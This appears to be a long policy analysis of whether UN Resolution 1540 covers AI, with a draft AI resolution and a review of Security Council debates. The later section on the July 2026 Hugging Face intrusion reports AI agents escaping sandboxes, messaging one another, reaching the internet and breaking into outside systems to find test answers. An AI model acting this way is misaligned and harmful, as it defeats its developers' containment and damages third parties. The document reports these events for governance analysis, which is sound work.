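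Export controls may apply differently to the model's answers. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for a UN journal on the resolution, explains that export control lists generally do not name AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, controls "technology", defined as information required to develop, produce or use a listed item. Kim gives the example of an engineer who writes software to spot faults in equipment that makes controlled materials. The technique is ordinary, but the software may need a licence because of its purpose.

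By the same reasoning, a chatbot's detailed instructions for producing a listed toxin could be controlled technology even if the chatbot itself is not. According to BIS, the US export control bureau, American rules already require a licence to send some technology related to chemical and biological weapons to any country, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

In practice this would cover few conversations with a chatbot, because control lists usually exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public, and much of what a chatbot tells a novice comes from published sources. The chatbot may help by choosing the right source and explaining why an experiment failed, which a licensing officer would struggle to distinguish from ordinary teaching.

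Some governments also have "catch-all" controls, under which a company needs permission to export unlisted goods if it knows that the buyer wants them for weapons of mass destruction. The European Union has one in its regulation on dual-use exports, which cites Resolution 1540 in its recitals. A catch-all could apply to an AI company without any addition to the control list, but only if the company knows of the buyer's purpose or the authorities have told it.

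### A design model that anyone can download

Biological design models learn from large collections of genetic or protein sequences and propose new ones. Researchers use them to look for drugs and enzymes, and some developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or adapt them. Those developers then have no list of users and cannot monitor how people use the models.

Paragraph 2 gives states little basis for acting against a developer who publishes a model for everybody. On an ordinary reading, that is not assisting a particular person's crime unless the developer hopes for that result. Paragraph 3 is hardly more useful. The Australia Group lists pathogens, toxins and equipment, along with related software and technology, but a general design model is not instructions for making any one of them, and it might propose an agent that is on no list.

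The resolution applies more readily when someone turns the design into physical material. American rules list certain toxins and their genetic elements, so a company that makes DNA to order may need a licence to ship those elements abroad. A newly invented sequence would not be covered until somebody updated the list. The ban in paragraph 2 would still apply to a person who made the new agent as a weapon.

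A government could put design models on its own list and require a licence before publication. It would have to act before the files are widely copied, because the duties in paragraph 3 to account for items and secure them make sense only while the holders are known. The American rule of January 2025 imposed no controls on models with published weights.

### Whose list counts

Whether the resolution covers AI that helps make weapons depends mostly on the second test for related materials, and each government largely decides whether that test is met. *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, notes that the resolution does not specify which items states must control. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* adds that the 1540 Committee does not require any particular list, and that each UN member may adopt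 the one it considers appropriate.

The footnote refers to "national control lists" without stating whose. If an entry on any country's list counted for everyone, the United States could have created duties for 192 other states in January 2025 by listing the weights of advanced models. Few governments would accept that, and India and Pakistan objected to outside lists in 2004. The more sensible reading is that each state's list binds only that state. If so, weights that could help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were arguably "related materials" for the United States while the entry was in force, but the entry did not make them so for any other state.

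The UK government's *Strategic Export Control Lists* (2025) sorts dual-use goods into ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. AI has no category of its own, though a model could be listed under computers. If Britain listed design models above some level of capability, paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 would oblige it to control them at home and at the border and to punish violations. A neighbour that didn't list them would have no such duty, and a developer could move there. Britain could also remove the entry later. The duty is binding under Chapter VII, but each state can largely choose whether it applies to AI.

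Countries that share a list could narrow this gap. The EU's 27 members share one, so a single amendment would change what counts as related materials in all of them.

### How much the models help

Whether a model "could be used" to make a weapon is partly a question of fact. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best experiment so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models.

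Of the participants with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The model users did better on most of the individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

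The trial found no large benefit but could not rule out a moderate one. Only four or five people in each group finished the workflow, too few to show much. The participants were novices, and the models are now more than a year old. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the newer evidence comes mostly from the models' developers.

According to Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, OpenAI rated its models' contribution to making such weapons as low in late 2023, meaning that they gave about as much information as a search engine. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biological capability. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached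 its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

These findings are consistent with the trial, because a well-resourced group already has people who can handle cells and may benefit from advice that a beginner cannot use. Resolution 1540 applies to both kinds of group, and Aum Shinrikyo, which had its own chemists and money, was closer to the well-resourced kind. The developers' judgements have a weakness as a basis for law. Each company writes its own thresholds and mostly tests its own models, so a licensing office that relied on these judgements would let exporters decide what needs a licence.

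### Proposals to widen the resolution

Punzi, a computer scientist in Pisa, proposes expanding the resolution to cover AI's influence on the development and spread of WMD, with guidelines to help states carry out the new provisions. She argues that an autonomous system designed to deliver such weapons already counts as a "means of delivery". Her argument is right for a drone built to spray a nerve agent, but it does not apply to the three situations above, because a chatbot delivers nothing.

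Punzi also believes that the resolution leaves out dual-use technology, because its provisions refer to items with the specific purpose of proliferation. This seems to be a misreading, since "specially designed" applies only to means of delivery, while related materials need only be things that "could be used" for weapons. In 2004 South Africa worried about the effect on hospitals and veterinary clinics because the draft covered dual-use goods. The gap in the resolution's coverage is that no control list names AI models.

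Her broadest argument is that generative AI might become a weapon of mass destruction by spreading disinformation that destabilises societies. That would stretch the term far beyond any harm the resolution deals with. It would also require states to regulate political speech under a non-proliferation mandate, which many governments would rightly resist, though others might welcome it as a pretext for censorship.

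Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* starts from a different danger, the autonomous drones and loitering munitions used in Libya. She suggests either updating the text of Resolution 1540 or passing a new UN resolution on emerging technologies. Both options would involve private companies, better monitoring and new definitions of the threat.

Nicolini expressly sets aside AI that helps with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so her case for reform mostly concerns conventional arms. She is probably right that armed groups can get AI-enabled drones more easily than WMD. But that supports creating a separate instrument, since adding such drones to Resolution 1540 would turn it into a general arms control measure. She also holds that the resolution's language does not cover software or digital technology at all, but she overlooks the word "technology"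 in the footnote and the software entries on the lists the footnote refers to.

Neither author proposes amendment text on assistance, which is the hardest part to draft. The text would have to specify how much help a model must be able to give before states have to control it, and who would measure that.

### The danger of targeting states

Kim is more cautious about controls. He explains that licensing officials usually weigh the item, its destination, the declared use and the end user, and argues that AI makes the first three less informative.

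The items to be controlled are hard to define. In 2020 the United States controlled certain software for analysing satellite and aerial images, using criteria that included a deep convolutional neural network, a standard method for recognising objects in pictures. Companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that this criterion only described a technique they all used. A buyer's declared use is unreliable because the buyer can retrain the model for another purpose. Kim cites a study in which researchers adapted a daytime surveillance system to work at night by training it further on infrared images, without needing the whole original dataset. Checking the destination is less useful when people can send software by email or rent computers in another country.

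Governments agree on well-known terrorist groups but on few other end users, and their view of a foreign laboratory or company depends on their relations with its government. If a foreign ministry dominates the licensing decision, a refusal may look like a judgment of the buyer's country. Kim fears that AI controls could in this way shift the resolution's focus from non-State actors to states, as some governments had feared in 2004. He wants countries to agree first on how to tell the two apart.

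The legal shift would be smaller than he suggests because, as Chatham House pointed out, the controls in paragraph 3 were never limited to private entities.

Politically, Kim's warning looks sound. The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 shut out every foreign national, whatever they wanted the models for, and American chip controls single out companies based in China. If states presented measures like these as carrying out Resolution 1540, the resolution would lose some support among developing countries. It would lose less support if the rule were based on conduct. Such a rule could, for example, require a company to refuse to help a user grow a listed pathogen for an attack, whether the user is in Boston or Karachi.

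### What Committee members have said

According to the UN's record of the Council's August 2025 debate, Algeria's representative said that rapid technological advances, including AI, had intensified the threat of non-State actors obtaining weapons of mass destruction. He also wanted to protect peaceful uses that help development. South Korea's representative asked the Committee to consider whether the matrix template, unchanged since 2017, dealt adequately with new science and technology. Panama's representative, speaking for his own country, worried about well-financed groups obtaining knowledge as well as materials.

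China's representative that day spoke mainly about export controls and access to peaceful technology. In March 2026, however, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI, gene editing and synthetic biology could be misused for proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). He called for global frameworks to govern them and repeated China's opposition to the abuse of export controls. China may therefore accept a discussion of AI in the Committee but resist any outcome that justifies American licensing.

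Russia is the clearest opponent. In August 2025 its representative called it unacceptable to bring topics "artificially" into the Committee's work. His examples included digital development and information security. He did not name AI, and Russia could still agree that a model that helps someone grow a pathogen is a biological weapons matter. But Russia could easily dismiss a proposal with "AI" in its title as digital policy, and arguments like Punzi's about disinformation would make that objection more plausible.

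Algeria and South Korea, which raised the subject most directly, left the Council, and therefore the Committee, at the end of 2025, so someone else will have to take it up.

### Four ways to bring AI in

Guidance is the easiest option. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?* records that members adopted their first voluntary technical reference guide on 8 September 2025. A later guide could explain how existing technology controls apply to AI models, and recommend catch-all rules for countries that have none. It could also build on paragraph 8(d) of the resolution, which calls on states to inform industry of its obligations, because many AI start-ups have probably never heard of it. Even a voluntary guide needs the consent of every Committee member, so Russia could block it.

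Some advice can come from outside the Committee. On 18 September 2025 the University of Warwick, in partnership with the UN disarmament office (UNODA), launched TechHorizon at a London workshop for AI researchers, defence educators, export control experts and officials. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025) describes the aim as finding out how British universities and policy specialists can help carry out the resolution, both by countering threats from new technology and by using that technology. Participants began work towards a possible roadmap. UNICRI's *Fourth issue of 1540 Compass*, a journal issue on emerging technologies, covers similar topics, including AI and non-State actors. These projects can go ahead without a Russian vote, but they have no authority to decide what the resolution requires of governments.

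A revised matrix would have more influence because it would cover every state in the same way. The Committee could add a cell to record whether a country controls technology sent electronically. That would fit the existing text and cover much more than AI. A cell on whether a country licenses AI models would be harder to justify, since the resolution does not clearly require such licensing, and members who dislike the subject would object that the Committee was inventing duties. The experts would also have to check any new cell for 193 states, and a third of their posts were vacant in March 2026.

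The comprehensive review due by December 2027 could discuss more fully whether the resolution covers AI that helps make weapons. In March 2026 Britain called the review an opportunity to develop clear recommendations to strengthen the resolution (UK government, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*). UNODA (2026) reports that many Council members stressed the preparations for the review and the need to appoint committee chairs on time and fill the expert posts.

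The 2016 review is a useful precedent. The Committee finished it in early December, and on 15 December the Council adopted Resolution 2325, which calls on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology. Resolution 2663 of 2022 has similar wording. This language already gives members a basis for discussing AI, though "calls upon" creates no duty. In 2022 members had a reason to agree on a text because the Committee's mandate was about to expire. The present mandate runs to 2032, so the Council could receive the 2027 review and do nothing.

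Only a new Council decision could settle the matter in law. It might expand the definition of related materials to include any AI model able to give substantial help with these weapons, even if no control list names it, or require states to make developers guard against such help. Any permanent member could veto it. An amendment would also reopen an agreement that took months to negotiate in 2004. Pakistan could ask in return for its working group on access to technology, and other countries could ask for firmer language on disarmament. Supporters of the resolution might reasonably decide that keeping the existing text, despite its gap on AI, is safer than renegotiating all of it.

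## A separate Security Council resolution on AI, drafted clause by clause

Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, does not cover AI that attacks computer networks or acts outside its developer's control, so such AI would need a separate resolution. The draft below rewrites each part of Resolution 1540 with AI as the subject, to help judge whether the same structure would suit that task. It is an original exercise and has no official standing.

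As an alternative to an amendment, Nicolini suggests a new resolution that would define AI-enabled weapons, regulate dual-use software, require states to control access to rented computing for training AI, and create international oversight of private developers. She thinks it would suit the technology better but could take years to negotiate. She lists subjects but doesn't draft clauses, and most of the difficulties appear only when the clauses are written.

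### The draft

The Council would first find, under Chapter VII, that the theft of the most capable AI models and the use of AI in mass attacks threaten international peace and security. The paragraphs would then follow the order of Resolution 1540:

1. All states shall refrain from giving any form of support to non-State actors that try to steal a covered model or to use AI in a mass attack.
2. All states shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws that prohibit any non-State actor from stealing a covered model, holding a stolen one, knowingly using AI in a mass attack, or knowingly helping somebody else to do so.
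3. All states shall (a) keep a register of the covered models and large computing sites on their territory, (b) require whoever holds a covered model to protect its weights against theft, (c) require large computing sites to check who their customers are, and (d) control the transfer of covered weights to other countries.
4. A Committee of all the Council's members, with a group of experts, shall report to the Council on how states carry out the resolution.
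5. Nothing in the resolution alters the weapons treaties, Resolution 1540, or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW.
6. The Council invites states with the means to do so to help others write the laws and train the officials they need.

A footnote would define a "covered model" as one trained with more than a set number of computing operations, or one that a national authority has found could substantially help with a mass attack. It would define a "mass attack" as one that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

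### Naming a hazard without a treaty

The Council could probably make the finding of a "threat to the peace" in the preamble, since the Charter leaves the term undefined. Security Council Report (2026) writes that such threats may now arise from "a line of code, an algorithmic process, or an autonomous action". SIPRI warns that civilian AI could help malicious actors learn how to develop prohibited weapons and make harmful hacking easier. Resolution 1540 already covers much of the danger from weapons, so the draft would mainly add coverage of hacking.

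The object of control is harder to define. In 2004 the Council did not have to define chemical weapons, because the CWC already had, and for related materials it could point to existing treaties and lists. No treaty defines a dangerous AI model. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes states' international commitments on AI as non-binding soft law and identifies the EU's AI Act as the first binding international regulation of AI.

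The draft therefore borrows from a domestic law, California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which applies to developers of frontier models. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are clear, but they come from one rich American state. A government with a small economy could fairly object that an attack causing $100 million in damage would cripple it.

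The computing power used in training is the easiest test of whether a model is covered, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, defend it as an indirect but objective measure of risk. Existing laws set different thresholds, however. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while California's law starts at ten times that number, 10^26.

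Any fixed number also goes out of date as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. The European Commission can already change the EU's number without a full vote in Parliament. The Security Council could leave revisions to the new Committee, but if the Committee worked by consensus, as the 1540 Committee does, a single member could block any change.

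Testing what a model can do would measure the danger more directly. But governments would have to agree on the tests and on what counts as substantial help, and so far developers have mostly decided both for themselves.

### Companies that lawfully hold the dangerous thing

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires states to ban private possession of the weapons, which makes sense because no private person has a lawful reason to own a nuclear warhead. If "frontier AI model" replaced "nuclear weapon" in that paragraph, every state would have to outlaw OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their Chinese competitors. With the same change, paragraph 1 would forbid governments to give those companies any support, including research contracts and tax breaks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals to model AI governance on nuclear institutions, lists the prominent role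 of non-state actors as one limit of the comparison.

The draft avoids this by banning theft and misuse while allowing possession. In effect it treats a frontier model like reactor fuel, which private power companies own in many countries. Resolution 1540 allows this as long as the state keeps track of the material and protects it under paragraph 3. An AI resolution would therefore depend mostly on its own paragraph 3, and states have made less progress on that part of Resolution 1540 than on criminal law.

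Resolution 1540's definition of a non-State actor excludes intelligence services and the contractors that build hacking tools for them. Intelligence services are probably the most capable of stealing model weights, and armed forces will train their own models. In 2004 the Council could say little about states' own weapons programmes because three treaties already covered them, however imperfectly. No treaty limits what a government may do with a frontier model, so an AI resolution that copied 1540 faithfully would restrain criminals but not governments.

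Countries without AI developers might ask why they should pass laws to protect the trade secrets of American and Chinese companies while the United States and China accept no limits themselves. South Africa, Iran and others made a similar complaint about nuclear disarmament in 2004, but Resolution 1540 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble.

The criminal-law paragraph is otherwise the easiest to write. The UN Convention on Cybercrime, which makes its parties criminalise intentional unauthorised access to computers, opened for signature in 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The Council took much of Resolution 1373 from a treaty not yet in force, and it could use the cybercrime convention in the same way. It would have to add the offence of holding stolen weights and cover employees who copy weights they have permission to open, which some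 countries do not treat as unauthorised access.

The word "knowingly" protects a company whose customers misuse its product without its knowledge. It also follows ordinary practice in the United States, where most criminal statutes, according to Just Security, require proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the conduct criminal. But the paragraph would not cover carelessness, however serious.

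### Weights, computing sites and exports

Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a government would learn very little from counting copies of a model, because a company that serves customers from several data centres needs several copies and may make more whenever demand rises. A useful register would record which covered models exist, which company holds each one and where it runs. Protecting the weights would mean limiting which employees can reach them, encrypting the files and raising an alarm when large amounts of data leave the network. The draft's criminal-law paragraph keeps the word "appropriate", and governments would probably want it here too, which would again leave the standard to each state.

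Paragraph 3(b) has no use once a developer has published a model's weights. The Council would have to exempt such models or forbid developers to publish the weights of models above the threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

Some evidence for that comes from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). Defenders can avoid this problem by running a model on their own computers. But attackers can run the same model, and OpenAI, whose agents carried out the intrusion, expects openly available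 models to reach comparable abilities soon. Exempting open models would be popular with countries that rely on them, but it would make the controls on closed models less effective every year.

Large computing sites are easier to find than files because they need buildings, chips and a lot of electricity. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^20 operations per second as an example of the capacity at which regulators might step in. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a site with that capacity would hold about 100,000 of them. At full speed it could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 28 hours.

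A site with 750 such chips, roughly the size at which the new American rule on remote access begins to apply, would need about five months. A developer could also divide the work among several sites, though it would go more slowly, and stay below a high threshold at each. Checks on customers would therefore matter at least as much as the register of sites.

Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a chip registry, customer checks and a record of each chip's successive owners. They want these tools for a system that could stop large training runs everywhere, and they admit that some of the hardware it needs is not ready. The registry and customer checks need no new hardware, so the Council could require them without accepting the case for a pause.

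Paragraph 3(d) would require every country to license exports of model weights, as the United States has tried to do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that export controls are run by states and supplier groups, not the IAEA, so an AI agency would likewise depend on governments. Without a supplier group's list to copy, each government would have to write its own control-list entry for weights, and a company could look for the country with the narrowest one.

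### Who would check

Resolution 1540 could leave verification to the IAEA and the OPCW. AI has no such agency, although Natorski cites a 2023 survey that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions.

National AI security institutes are one candidate. Britain has one, and several other countries have similar bodies. According to Wasil and colleagues, governments set them up to measure the risks of advanced AI and improve the science of testing it. Their staff can examine a frontier model, which few people at the UN could do. But each institute belongs to the government whose companies it tests, and much of its access depends on those companies' consent. It resembles a national nuclear regulator more than the IAEA, whose job is to check governments.

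China would have little reason to accept an American institute's assurance that an American company had secured its weights, and the same would be true in reverse. Joint tests by institutes from several countries would be more convincing, if the developers and their governments allowed them.

Within the UN, the Council could turn to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 members review existing research and publish assessments. They serve as individuals and do not represent governments, so they would be well placed to advise on which models to cover and when to change the threshold. But the panel has no right to enter a company or examine an unreleased model, and it cannot tell the Council whether a particular developer has protected its weights.

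The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the unit that uses these powers has 36 people, according to TNW, a technology news site. The rules apply only to companies that do business in the EU.

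The Stimson Center notes that the 1540 Committee's experts, unlike those of the Council's other committees, have no agreed mandate to approach a state without being prompted. The Council could give the new AI committee's experts that mandate from the start, but it would do little to help them learn how companies protect their model weights. A detailed report on that protection would be useful to a thief, and the committee would include the governments that might most want to steal the weights. States would probably describe their laws and leave out security arrangements, so the experts would again be reading legal texts.

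Nicolini suggests software audits, documentation that developers submit for each model, and oversight of access to cloud computing. All three would produce better evidence than a matrix, but auditors need a legal right to enter, which only a national government or the EU could readily grant.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes referring serious or repeated violations to a multilateral enforcement body, much as the IAEA's board can report a country to the Security Council. States could then tighten export controls, and violators could lose access to shared computing. If the Council were that body, the United States and China could each veto any penalty.

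Assistance under paragraph 6 would differ from assistance under Resolution 1540. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would mainly need help with computer-crime laws, police training and customer checks at data centres. Many would ask for more. Wasil and colleagues found that security agreements attract members by sharing benefits, as the IAEA and the OPCW do when they support peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry. The preamble to Resolution 1540 says that preventing proliferation "should not hamper international cooperation" for peaceful purposes. Developing countries could cite that sentence to ask for computing power or access to models, which costs far more than legal advice.

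### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards and confined them to sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that it believed had no access to the open internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company had not intended to release was mainly responsible for what followed. Copies of the model, working as agents that carried out long tasks by themselves, found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

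Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

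The draft would have done very little here. Paragraph 1 would not have applied, because no government was supporting an attack. The agents obtained limited private data and nobody was hurt, so the intrusion was nowhere near a mass attack.

Even with a lower threshold for damage, paragraph 2 would not have applied, because it requires intent. An AI agent might conceivably count as an "entity" in the definition of a non-State actor, but a court cannot punish a program. A court can punish OpenAI, which is also an entity, but the company apparently did not know what its models were doing.

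Some American lawyers think existing law could apply more widely. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and an outside connection could count as reckless. They also cite Robert Morris, whose conviction an appeals court upheld in 1991 after his self-copying program spread through university and military computers.

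The comparison is weaker than it looks because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, while OpenAI was trying to contain its models. The provision still requires the access itself to be intentional. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system gains the unauthorized access.

Britain's law may be narrower still. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain unauthorised access. The firm asks whether it should be a crime to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. The Council could put such an offence into paragraph 2, but that would require every country to adopt a crime that even Britain may not have. Fear of prosecution might also discourage companies from reporting accidents.

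Paragraph 3 comes closest. The US government might have learned from a register that OpenAI held a powerful unreleased model, if the register covered models from training onwards. But the duty to protect weights is meant to prevent theft, and this attack did not require stealing them. The model could stay on OpenAI's computers while its agents sent commands over the internet.

Nuclear law deals with theft and accidents in separate instruments. Safeguards and physical protection guard against diversion and theft. One convention covers the safety of power plants, and another, adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, requires early notice of accidents. Resolution 1540 is about weapons and theft, so its text offers no model for an accident clause.

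To cover such cases, a resolution would also have to require states to make developers contain powerful models during training and testing and promptly report serious incidents, even when nobody has been hurt. OpenAI's experience supports both requirements. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues.

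Existing reporting laws did not clearly require OpenAI to tell the authorities. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

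Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They doubt that an intrusion with little financial damage and no injuries met the condition about catastrophe. In California, a deputy director of the governor's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation.

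The EU's rules have similar gaps. Their definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Providers' duties under Article 55 of the AI Act begin only when a model is on the market (TNW, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*), and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the July attack. OpenAI did file an EU report on a separate episode, in which its agents took over a German wiki, though nobody has demonstrated measurable harm there.

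Outsiders learned about the July attack mainly because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish. The independent investigation also depended on OpenAI's consent. Mission Local reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined an 18-day period and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

### A narrower resolution on theft and criminal misuse

A much narrower resolution could still be useful. It would keep the offences in paragraph 2 and the duty to protect weights in paragraph 3(b), but leave out the register, export controls and provisions on accidents.

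The best argument for a separate resolution is that a stolen model works equally well in any country. A thief would look for a country where holding stolen weights is not a crime and the police have no grounds to help foreign investigators. American and European laws cannot prevent this, but a binding Council decision could require every government to make holding stolen weights a crime. The UK government values Resolution 1540 for the same reason, describing it as the only universal, legally binding instrument of its kind. The only new duty on private developers would be to protect their weights, and governments could accept the text without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

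The places with the most demanding AI laws could report much of what they already have as their national measures.

| Duty | European Union | United States | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish theft and criminal use | members' computer-crime laws | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | no common offence of holding stolen weights |
| Protect weights | AI Act, for the riskiest models on the market | California's law, through developers' own published plans | unreleased models in the EU, no federal standard in the US |
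| Report incidents | mostly after actual harm | California, New York and Illinois, mostly after actual harm | thefts and escapes in which nobody is hurt |
| Check compliance | AI Office, with access to models | state officials, without mandatory outside audits | no international check |

The United States could also cite a June 2026 executive order that, according to Cohen and colleagues, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

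These laws would do more to fill in a matrix than to prevent theft. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan but sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to the Assembly's analysis of the bill. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee told the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying, according to Mission Local. The law does give officials information about more than released products, because developers must send Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. But a developer whose model weights were stolen currently has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI has asked for a stricter law, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

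The United States would also be answerable for the whole country, not just for three states. It has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local. Federal computer-crime law applies everywhere, but Congress or a federal agency would have to add the missing duty to protect weights.

A narrow resolution would therefore change the law most in countries that have no frontier developers, where it would remove hiding places for thieves. That would help against criminals, but it would not restrain a foreign intelligence service. The resolution would also have had no bearing on the events of July 2026.

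If Council members wanted to cover accidents as well, a reporting duty would be the easiest addition, since a government can require a company to report an incident without first deciding how models should be contained. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company could send a simple notice first and the details once it has dealt with the emergency. They also point out that the AI Act already lets the EU share confidential information with other countries under special agreements. When an incident affects computers abroad, the Council could ask states to share reports in the same way, after removing the company's technical secrets.

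## The Security Council's AI debates and the chances of a binding resolution

Any Security Council resolution on AI, even a narrow one against stealing models, needs nine votes and no veto. The Council has discussed AI at five main meetings since July 2023, and four of its members issued a joint statement at the end of 2025. As of early December 2026, the Council had not adopted a resolution on AI.

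### Three meetings and a joint statement

Britain called the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, when it held the Council's monthly rotating presidency. China's representative said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the American representative warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States called the second meeting in December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. Britain, China, France and Russia all spoke, as Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* records.

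Members have also held informal sessions on AI. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists one on hate speech and disinformation, organised by Albania and the United Arab Emirates in December 2023, and one on safe and inclusive AI, organised by Greece, France and South Korea in April 2025. Small countries can use such sessions to raise a subject, but members cannot take decisions in them.

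The Council held its third formal meeting on AI on 24 September 2025, as the main event of South Korea's presidency. South Korea's president chaired it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the briefers (Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Secretary-General António Guterres recalled that governments had agreed on rules for nuclear arms and aviation, and warned that time was running out to do the same for AI, according to the United Nations transcript. The American position had changed by then. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI worldwide (Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). He also called the idea that AI might threaten human survival an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN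 Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

On 31 December 2025, as its two-year term on the Council ended, Slovenia issued a statement with France, Denmark and Greece. The four promised to keep following what AI means for the Council's work and insisted that the use of AI must comply with international law, but they took no position on how to govern it. The Stimson Center attributes the careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Denmark and Greece leave the Council at the end of 2026, which will leave France as the only one of the four on it.

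### The frontier AI meeting of September 2026

France called a Security Council meeting for 23 September 2026, while heads of government were in New York for the General Assembly, and its foreign minister chaired it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possibility of people losing control of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bengio addressed the members. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

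France argued that AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise in computer attacks, biology and chemistry. This is a fairly strong reason to involve the Council, which already treats the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace. But the argument supports widening Resolution 1540 at least as well as it supports adopting a separate text, and it does not apply to an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

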